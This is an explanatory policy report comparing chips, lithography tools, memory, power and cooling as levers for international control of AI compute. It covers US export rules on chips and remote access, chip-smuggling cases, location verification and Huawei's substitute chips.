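# Chips, chipmaking tools, memory, power or cooling: which physical input to AI is the best lever for international control

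## The physical chain behind AI and three tests for a lever

Artificial intelligence needs very large amounts of calculation, or compute, which depends on physical goods. Machines print circuits onto silicon to make processors, packaging plants join the processors to the memory that holds their data, and data centres supply electricity and remove heat. Some of these goods have a single supplier in the world, while others come from ordinary industries with firms in many countries.

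A lever, or chokepoint, is a physical input that a government or group of governments can withhold, ration or monitor to affect what AI others can build or run. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Memory, power equipment and cooling are other possible levers. Control may mean denying an input to a rival while everyone else can still buy it, or limiting everyone, including the governments that impose the limit.

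### How AI compute comes about

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer in thousands of steps that add and remove material. Lithography sets the pattern for these circuits. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine shines light onto it through a mask, which acts as a stencil for one layer of the design. The "3 nm" label for one generation of chips no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. A wafer of that generation is exposed about 70 times.

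About 20 of the 70 use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, and only the Dutch company ASML ships machines for it. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, described one in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. A laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times, making the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. About 18 mirrors steer the light. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at around nine g, and must be positioned to within about a nanometre. Each machine sells for $300–400 million. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

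Other factories make memory. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) are too slow for AI, because a processor that multiplies huge tables of numbers sits idle until the numbers arrive. Memory makers therefore stack DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel calculates that one stack of the current generation, HBM4, delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that each bit of HBM takes three to four times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM.

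Advanced packaging joins the processor to the HBM stacks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, uses a version called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a silicon interposer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes the interposer as a thin wiring layer with connections dense enough to carry the traffic between them. People call the finished package an AI chip.

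Server makers then mount the chips in racks, along with ordinary processors and network switches, and operators fill data centres with the racks. A large model does not fit on one chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, split its production model across 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks, so the chips have to sit close together to perform well.

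Electricity usually reaches the site through large power transformers, custom-built units that step down the grid's high voltage. Some sites generate their own electricity, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Practically all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment moves outdoors.

### One gigawatt, traced back to the tools

The AI industry measures its planned data centers in gigawatts. Suppose a site draws one gigawatt, including cooling, and its owner fills it with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which are sold mainly in a rack of 72 called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Rubin is a current chip, and the Vera Rubin line brought in $20 billion in a single quarter, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

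Estimates of how many Vera Rubin GPUs a gigawatt can run differ by more than a factor of two. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000, which is equivalent to 400,000 per gigawatt. That leaves 2.5 kW for each GPU and its share of everything else on the site, but the GPU alone is rated at 2.3 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. NVIDIA's count is possible only if the GPUs run well below their rating.

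A rule of thumb from Epoch AI suggests the opposite. It multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. For the H100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 700 watts, the rule gives 1.75 kW per chip and about 570,000 chips per gigawatt. For Rubin it gives 5.75 kW per chip and about 174,000 chips per gigawatt. But Epoch AI based the factor on a data centre with the previous generation of racks, and the factor probably overstates the overhead for GPUs that draw as much power as Rubin.

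Foxconn, which builds AI servers, has published a number in between. Its chairman put a one-gigawatt Rubin site at up to 3,557 racks and $47 billion, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about 256,000 GPUs at 3.9 kW each, counting all of the site's power, and the table uses this GPU count. The number of memory stacks per GPU comes from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

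| Link in the chain | Amount for one gigawatt | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 3,557 | Foxconn, via Mujtaba |
| Rubin GPUs | about 256,000 | 72 per rack |
| HBM4 stacks | about 2.05 million | 8 per GPU, from 박 |
| 3 nm wafers | about 55,000 | Patel |
| 5 nm wafers | about 6,000 | Patel |
| DRAM wafers | about 170,000 | Patel, for all the DRAM in the site |
| EUV exposures | about 2 million | 20 for each 3 nm wafer (1.1 million), the rest for 5 nm and memory |
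| EUV tools | about 3.5, working for a year | 75 wafers an hour, 90 per cent of the time |
| Transformer capacity at the grid connection | about 1,050 MVA | 1 GW at a power factor of 0.95 |
| Heat to remove | 1 GW | all the electricity drawn |

The 3 nm wafer figure is the least certain entry. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes Rubin as two large dies (single pieces of silicon) in one package. The biggest die that an EUV machine can print is 26 by 33 mm, and about 60 of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data gives a typical yield (the share of dies that pass testing) of 50 to 85 per cent at advanced nodes. On these figures, 256,000 GPUs should take roughly 10,000 to 17,000 wafers, a third of Patel's figure or less. The site's ordinary processors and network switches also use 3 nm wafers, but they would have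 to take more than twice as much silicon as the GPUs to close the gap. Chiam and colleagues use a rate close to Patel's, about 109,000 wafers for 700,000 Rubin GPUs, which would mean about 40,000 for this site. But they write for SemiAnalysis, as Patel does, so their figure is not an independent check.

The doubt about the number of logic wafers has a smaller effect on the number of tools, because memory and 5 nm wafers account for about 900,000 of the 2 million exposures either way. With 17,000 logic wafers instead of 55,000, the total falls to about 1.2 million exposures, and the site needs the yearly output of two tools instead of three and a half. In both cases the tools cost far less than the data centre they supply. Patel puts the EUV machines at $1.2 billion and the data centre at roughly $50 billion, and the machines will make chips for another site the following year.

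The arithmetic is simpler for transformers, at the other end of the chain. Engineers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A load's figure in MVA is slightly higher than its useful power in megawatts because current and voltage do not rise and fall exactly together. If each transformer handles 300 MVA, four carry the load and a careful owner buys a fifth as a spare. The electricity then goes through at least one more stage of smaller transformers before it reaches the racks, so the total on site is more than double the table's figure.

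Rubin racks require liquid cooling. The 72-GPU system that ASUS showed in November 2026 is fully liquid-cooled, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). Removing a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 24 tonnes a second. NVIDIA lets the coolant enter at 45°C, which is hotter than outdoor air almost anywhere, so much of the heat can leave through radiators without refrigeration.

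### Three tests, and the four properties they descend from

Three questions decide how good a lever each of these inputs makes.

- **Concentration** is how few firms and countries supply the input. The fewer there are, the fewer governments have to agree.
- **Verifiability** is how reliably an outsider can find, count and track the input or its use.
- **Substitutability** is how quickly, and at what cost, someone whom the suppliers refuse can replace the input or do without it. Here a low score makes the better lever.

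The tests draw heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that governments can govern AI through compute because compute has four properties. It is detectable, since large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since chips can be counted and their specifications measured. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated.

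Sastry and colleagues used those properties to compare compute with the other inputs to AI, namely data, algorithms and talent, and compute was the only one they rated high on all four. This is mostly because anyone can copy a published algorithm at no cost, whereas a chip that one company is using is not available to another. The list needs some changes for choosing among physical goods. Excludability does not distinguish them, because a seller can refuse to deliver a power transformer just as easily as a stack of HBM.

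Verifiability combines detectability and quantifiability, and the links of the chain differ on it. A transformer for a gigawatt site is very large and bolted to the ground, while a stack of HBM measures about 11 by 11 mm and is sealed in a package with the processor. An inspector who knows only how many chips a country has knows little about its computing power, because chips vary in performance. One gigawatt can power about 570,000 H100s or 256,000 Rubins, and the Rubins provide far more computing power in total.

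None of the four corresponds to substitutability. The closest point is Sastry and colleagues' remark that supply is inelastic, meaning that manufacturers cannot raise output quickly. The substitutability test instead covers whether a buyer who cannot get the goods can find another seller, start making them at home, or design a system that works without them.

Packaging shows that concentration alone does not make an input a good lever. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about nine-tenths of the world's CoWoS capacity, all of it TSMC's. But TSMC nearly doubled that capacity within the year, and a buyer it turned away could go elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues name other firms that can do the same work or something close to it. Nvidia has already sent some H200 chips to one of them, Amkor, and Intel has a rival method that Google's and Amazon's chips are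 starting to use.

By the same estimates, the four designers also took about nine-tenths of all HBM by value, but only about a tenth of the advanced logic wafers. If a government had taken a tenth of the world's HBM off the market that year, the output of AI chips would have fallen by nearly as much. If it had taken a tenth of the logic wafers, manufacturers could have made fewer phones and laptops instead. An input in HBM's position is the binding constraint, the one in shortest supply, and adding more of the other inputs does not raise output. The binding constraint changes from year to year, so the strength of a lever does too.

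### Stock, flow and why upstream levers act late

Every link in the chain has a stock, which is what already exists, and a flow, which is what manufacturers add each year. A government that stops sales stops the flow, but the stock keeps working.

A halt in sales takes effect faster when yearly sales are large relative to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, and Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. A worldwide stop on chip sales would therefore have a noticeable effect within months. A stop on sales of EUV tools would take longer to matter. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 of them, and ASML makes about 70 a year. If ASML stopped shipping them, a year later the world would still have about four-fifths of the tools it would otherwise have had, and every existing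 one would still be printing wafers.

Controls also take time to work, because goods already in production continue down the chain. Epoch AI estimates that logic wafer production comes about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging and HBM about eight weeks before. A ban on HBM would therefore leave about two months of chips still on their way, plus whatever buyers had stockpiled. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025. For tools the delay is years, because a new fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than one for a data centre. Cutting electricity is the only measure that directly affects existing chips, because they cannot run without power.

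The stock also loses value more slowly than people used to assume. Patel reports that some AI companies signed contracts to rent H100s, by then two generations old, for another two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour. The chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. New chips were scarce, and better software was getting more work out of old ones.

A ban far up the chain gives its target time to work on substitutes. That time is shorter if the target has no stock of the input, because a country without EUV tools loses output from the day its first one would have started running. Once an upstream ban does reduce output, the effect lasts, because the machines stay in use for years. Patel's projection of 700 EUV tools in 2030 includes machines that ASML shipped around 2020. At his rate of three and a half tools per gigawatt, a buyer denied one machine loses the chips for nearly three gigawatts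 over ten years.

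## The case for controlling finished AI chips

Finished AI chips are more specific to AI than any other input in the chain, so refusing to sell them to a country harms little besides its AI. Nvidia designs the H200 for data centres that train and run models, and a country that cannot buy it can still make phones, cars and power stations. Refusing to sell the country lithography machines or transformers would hurt those industries as well. Chip controls can still affect products made for other uses. The American performance threshold also covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

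Chips can also be counted and measured, as Sastry and colleagues stress. Sellers have invoices for the chips they ship, and a government can set a numerical limit on performance.

Only a few companies design and make most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced-node fabrication. It also estimates that Nvidia's chips account for roughly 60 per cent of the computing power in AI chips sold so far. Google and Amazon design most of the rest, but mainly for their own data centres. A government that wants to stop sales to outsiders therefore has to deal mostly with Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both of which are American.

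The shortage of chips strengthens the case, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC's chief executive put demand for its advanced processes at about three times what it could produce. During such a shortage, a chip sold to China is one that an American or allied company goes without. Refusing an order also costs the seller less when other buyers are waiting. When regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had confirmed American orders.

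The trade is not one for one, though, because giving up an H200 frees only part of the capacity needed to make a Rubin GPU. TSMC makes the H200's processor on an older line than Rubin's, and a Rubin GPU needs two large dies where an H200 needs one. The two chips compete for packaging and memory-factory space more than for the same wafers.

Supporters also argue that chip controls can cover existing chips, because a government can forbid owners to rent them to certain customers. The United States began doing this in November 2026.

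### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules for chips. The rules also apply to chips made abroad, because the US claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. Without that claim, an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Shenzhen might never come under American law.

The basic test is a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Counting the bits stops a maker from changing the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

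The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, requires a licence for data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs one if its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. A lower tier covers some chips between these limits.

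Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just within the export limits. The first controls, in October 2022, limited the speed of connections between chips, and Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped that criterion and covered the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than an H100. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20's TPP greatly understated its ability to do that work. The government began requiring export licenses for the H20 in April 2025.

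Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Before the rule, they presumed that they would deny any licence to export an H200 to China.

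| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as sold in 72-GPU racks | about 40,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

An exporter who wants the lenient treatment has to meet several conditions:

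- The chips must go to China from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from the batch.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers of the same product.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

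The volume cap also prevents Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20, a weaker chip made for China. A cut-down Blackwell could probably score below 21,000, but the cap is half of a product's American sales, so Nvidia could not export any if it sold the chip only in China. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

In practice, few H200s are being sold to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly relays Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

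BIS issued the January rule without prior public comment, and it took effect on the day of publication. This speed makes chip controls convenient, but it also makes them easy to loosen. A target that expects looser controls can wait, and a partner government that has stopped its own exporters from selling to certain customers may find that Washington has just allowed American companies to supply them.

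### Chips in other people's data centres

Before November 2026 a Chinese company could use restricted chips without importing or smuggling them, by renting time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks of Blackwell chips, about 2,300 GPUs, for a Shanghai AI company to use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies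 with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s or 300 Blackwells (roughly four racks). The Indonesian installation would be nearly eight times the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites.

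The rule can reach chips already abroad in two ways. First, it covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers and then reassigns them to a Chinese one can break the rule, even if it had no part in the original export. Second, data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

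The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US. It formally repeals most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing requirements worldwide by country tier. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

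Controls on rented compute are hard to enforce because liability depends on what the exporter or operator knows about the customer, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or reseller whose ownership is difficult to trace. Customs officers also have no shipment to inspect, since the customer uses the chips over ordinary network connections.

### What Congress may add

Congress is close to putting stricter limits into law through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The chairman's approval was the last the negotiators needed, according to Faisal, but the bill had not passed by 4 December.

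One of its measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials already presume that they will refuse those sales, so the immediate effect would be small. But BIS could no longer reverse the policy by itself, as it did for the H200. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act, a separate measure on chipmaking tools, belongs to the case for controlling lithography. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing objected when the measures were added to the bill in July.

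### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The number smuggled is hard to establish, and the published estimates cover different periods and rely on different evidence.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from press reports and known smuggling cases and had to judge how much smuggling those sources missed.

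In July 2025 the Financial Times found, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Servers with eight Blackwell chips were selling for about half a million dollars each, so $1 billion would have bought around 16,000 chips. At that rate, about 65,000 chips would reach China in a year, half the middle estimate for 2024. The newspaper counted only documented sales, so its figure should be low, and the two estimates are compatible.

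In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The group had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the company passed many of the servers on to China and that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. By November a $2.5 billion smuggling scandal had drawn in another executive, according to AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026).

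These cases show that police can trace chips, but in the larger one, several years of controls had not stopped an alleged scheme of that size. If each server cost half a million dollars and even a fifth of them reached China, one group of sellers supplied about 8,000 chips, close to the low end of the range for the whole of 2024. The true total is probably well above the low end.

Smuggling raises the price of chips and leaves buyers without the manufacturer's support. It also makes very large clusters harder to assemble, since thousands of matching chips have to arrive together with the right networking. Even so, the amount smuggled is not small. If most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100-class, the middle estimate for that year amounts to about as much compute as Huawei would have produced in 2025, by the American government's estimate of its output.

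### Proving where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch chips that go missing after a legal sale. In the signal-based version, each chip holds a secret digital key that its owner cannot read. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A server in Singapore could therefore check a chip that its buyer declared to be in southern Malaysia. If the chip were in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, the reply would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

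The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it should be. It is less useful when the response is late or never comes, because a busy network, a broken server or a chip in storage produces the same result as a smuggled chip. It also works poorly near a border. If someone extracts the key, a small device at the declared site can respond in place of a chip that has left. The test's main limitation is that it does not show who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents all its GPUs to a company in Shanghai would still pass.

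Whether chipmakers can do this at scale has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. On 30 November, it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

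No American law required location verification as of 4 December. The Chip Security Act, another measure in the defence bill, would tell the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within a year of enactment. Rehman's lay commentary, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the department choose from about four mechanisms, including signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, and the alleged dummy servers suggest this is a practical worry.

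The committee's text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that has been in the same foreign data centre since 2024 would need no tracking mechanism until somebody moved or sold it. The millions of chips already in place would therefore stay outside the scheme for most of their working lives, so the rental rule reaches the existing stock much better than tracking does. Registries and inspections could fill part of the gap.

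### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Buyers that Nvidia has to refuse can turn to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative. Huawei's 910C joins two processor dies in one package and does roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, which is four-fifths of an H200's and less than a third of a Blackwell's. Its memory delivers about 3,200 gigabytes a second, two-thirds of the H200's figure.

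Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about four times the electricity. A country with plenty of power can accept that, but the system also needs five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips.

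The planned successor to Huawei's Ascend 910C did not look likely to close the gap. The company's September 2025 roadmap listed the Ascend 950, due in 2026, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, lower than the 910C's, although one version has faster memory. The chips planned for 2027 and 2028 would each double the speed of the one before.

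Chips are attractive to control because a government can easily count the ones its own companies sell. This advantage shrinks as the target country learns to make its own chips, because a rival's production is much harder to see. For example, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of dies that TSMC had made before it learned who they were for.

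Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Even if it met that plan and put two in every package, it would have 800,000 chips of the 910C's class, with the compute of about 630,000 H100s. A single gigawatt site could hold nearly that many H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, 4 per cent in 2026 and a smaller share in 2027. Inputs further up the supply chain, above all memory, limit Huawei's output.

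Opponents of the controls reply that refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei a protected market, while selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. This argument is strongest if Huawei lacks customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Output figures suggest that this is the situation for now. CNAS adds that because China is so short of chips, imports free other chips for military or security users, even when the imported ones go to an approved buyer.

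That answer depends on Huawei's chip output staying small. A tenfold rise would still leave it behind Nvidia, but it would give China enough compute to train large models without American chips. A ban on finished chips would then constrain China much less.

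## The case for controlling lithography tools

China can replace Nvidia's chips only if it can print its own, and almost every machine that prints fine circuits comes from ASML. Controls on these machines address the main weakness of chip controls, which is that they become less effective as Huawei makes more chips. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, calls the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

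ASML is the only company that ships EUV tools, and it dominates immersion DUV, the older method that shines 193 nm light through water. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts it at 98.7 per cent. The only other established supplier of immersion tools is Nikon, in Japan. Together, the Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore stop nearly all sales of immersion tools, and the Dutch government alone could stop sales of EUV tools.

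The machines are also few and large. ASML ships roughly 130 immersion tools a year and even fewer EUV tools, while chip companies ship millions of AI chips. ASML's most advanced EUV system weighs 180 tonnes and is about the size of a school bus, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Smuggling one is harder than smuggling a server under a false label, because the buyer needs ASML's engineers to rebuild it on site.

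Replacing ASML would take a long time. Even with the best suppliers of lasers and mirrors, the company took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019.

### Why the older machines can print 7 nm chips

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics focus on the wafer:

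smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion machine uses 193 nm light, and the water between its lens and the wafer lets its NA reach 1.35, compared with a limit of 1 in air. Its smallest half-pitch is therefore about 36 nm, which means lines at least 72 nm apart. An EUV machine with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33 can reach about 10 nm, or lines 20 nm apart. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses.

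The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm, too fine for one immersion exposure, so chipmakers use multi-patterning. They print every second line, etch those lines into a layer underneath, coat the wafer again, shift the pattern sideways and print the lines in between. Two exposures can produce lines about 40 nm apart. The finest wiring on a 5 nm chip repeats about every 30 nm and needs three or four exposures.

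SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. Each additional exposure takes machine time and adds coating and etching steps. The patterns also have to line up, and even ASML's best immersion machine places one over another only to within 2.5 nm, an eighth of the width of a 20 nm line. If each exposure spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, 36 extra exposures would spoil about 30 per cent.

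Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 per cent of the dies it produces are good. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, and TSMC gets 70 per cent good dies from the same design, a good die from SMIC costs about five times as much. A company trying to make a profit on phones would not accept that, but Huawei has few other suppliers.

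### What 90 machines can print

China already has a large number of immersion machines. ASML shipped 129 in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that 70 per cent of them, or about 90, went to Chinese buyers. They put each machine's maximum output at 2.4 million wafer passes (exposures of a whole wafer) a year, or 275 an hour without stopping. At that rate, the 90 machines could make about 216 million passes a year.

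The number of finished wafers depends on how many lithography passes each one needs. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that factories have to print about 12 of the layers two to four times. They do not say how many of the steps need an immersion machine, or whether the 80 already includes the repeats. The table covers these possibilities. Its last column assumes that the machines achieve half the ceiling, because they stop for maintenance and wait between batches.

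| Immersion passes per wafer | Assumption | Wafers a year at the ceiling | Wafers a year at half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 layers printed twice; older dry machines do the rest | 9.0 million | 4.5 million |
| 48 | 12 layers printed four times; older dry machines do the rest | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 80 | Immersion machines do every step; the 80 includes repeats | 2.7 million | 1.4 million |
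| 116 | Immersion machines do every step; three repeats of 12 layers come on top | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the machines could support "several million" 7 nm wafers a year. The table's figures match this estimate only if the machines run almost constantly or if dry machines do much of the patterning.

Even the lowest figure is far more than Huawei needs. The company reportedly planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest possible size, so a 20 per cent yield gives 12 good dies per wafer, and the plan would take about 133,000 wafers. At half the ceiling, five machines could process them if each wafer needs 48 passes, and 13 machines could if each needs 116.

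The estimate depends most on how many of the machines print AI chips. Chinese factories also use them to make memory and ordinary chips for cars and appliances. If only a tenth of the 90 printed Ascend dies, they would produce between 1.1 million and 2.7 million a year on the same assumptions, and Huawei's plan falls within that range. The number of machines would also be different if the 70 per cent share measured the value of sales. The estimate leaves out the etching and deposition tools, which multi-patterning uses heavily.

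A ban on new immersion machines would do little to limit Huawei's AI chip production in the next few years, since the machines bought in one year could print all of those chips several times over. The ban would matter more if China tried to match Nvidia, because that would take many times more wafers and, without EUV, several immersion passes for every fine layer.

### How the controls left room for stockpiling

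The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, after the United States began pressing it to do so in 2018. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China. The block is the most successful part of the controls, and it forces SMIC to rely on multi-patterning.

The restrictions on immersion machines came later and were narrower. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal, unpublished understanding to limit sales of lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. The Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment in June 2023, and Japan introduced one for 23 types of equipment the same year. The Dutch rule at first applied only to the newest immersion models, and the government added older ones in September 2024.

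Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's system sales reached 41 per cent in 2024, then fell to 33 per cent in 2025 and about 20 per cent in 2026. Most of the immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024 were from the NXT:1980 series, which is older than the models the Dutch first restricted.

Fedasiuk and Torres blame much of this on rules that depend on who the buyer is or what it says it will make. A company not on an American blacklist can buy a machine for 28 nm chips that can also print 7 nm ones. They propose limits based on a machine's specifications, such as its aperture and how accurately it aligns patterns, and want governments to refuse licences for all of China by default. They accept that buyers might import the parts separately and assemble a machine at home, but consider this much harder than buying a complete one.

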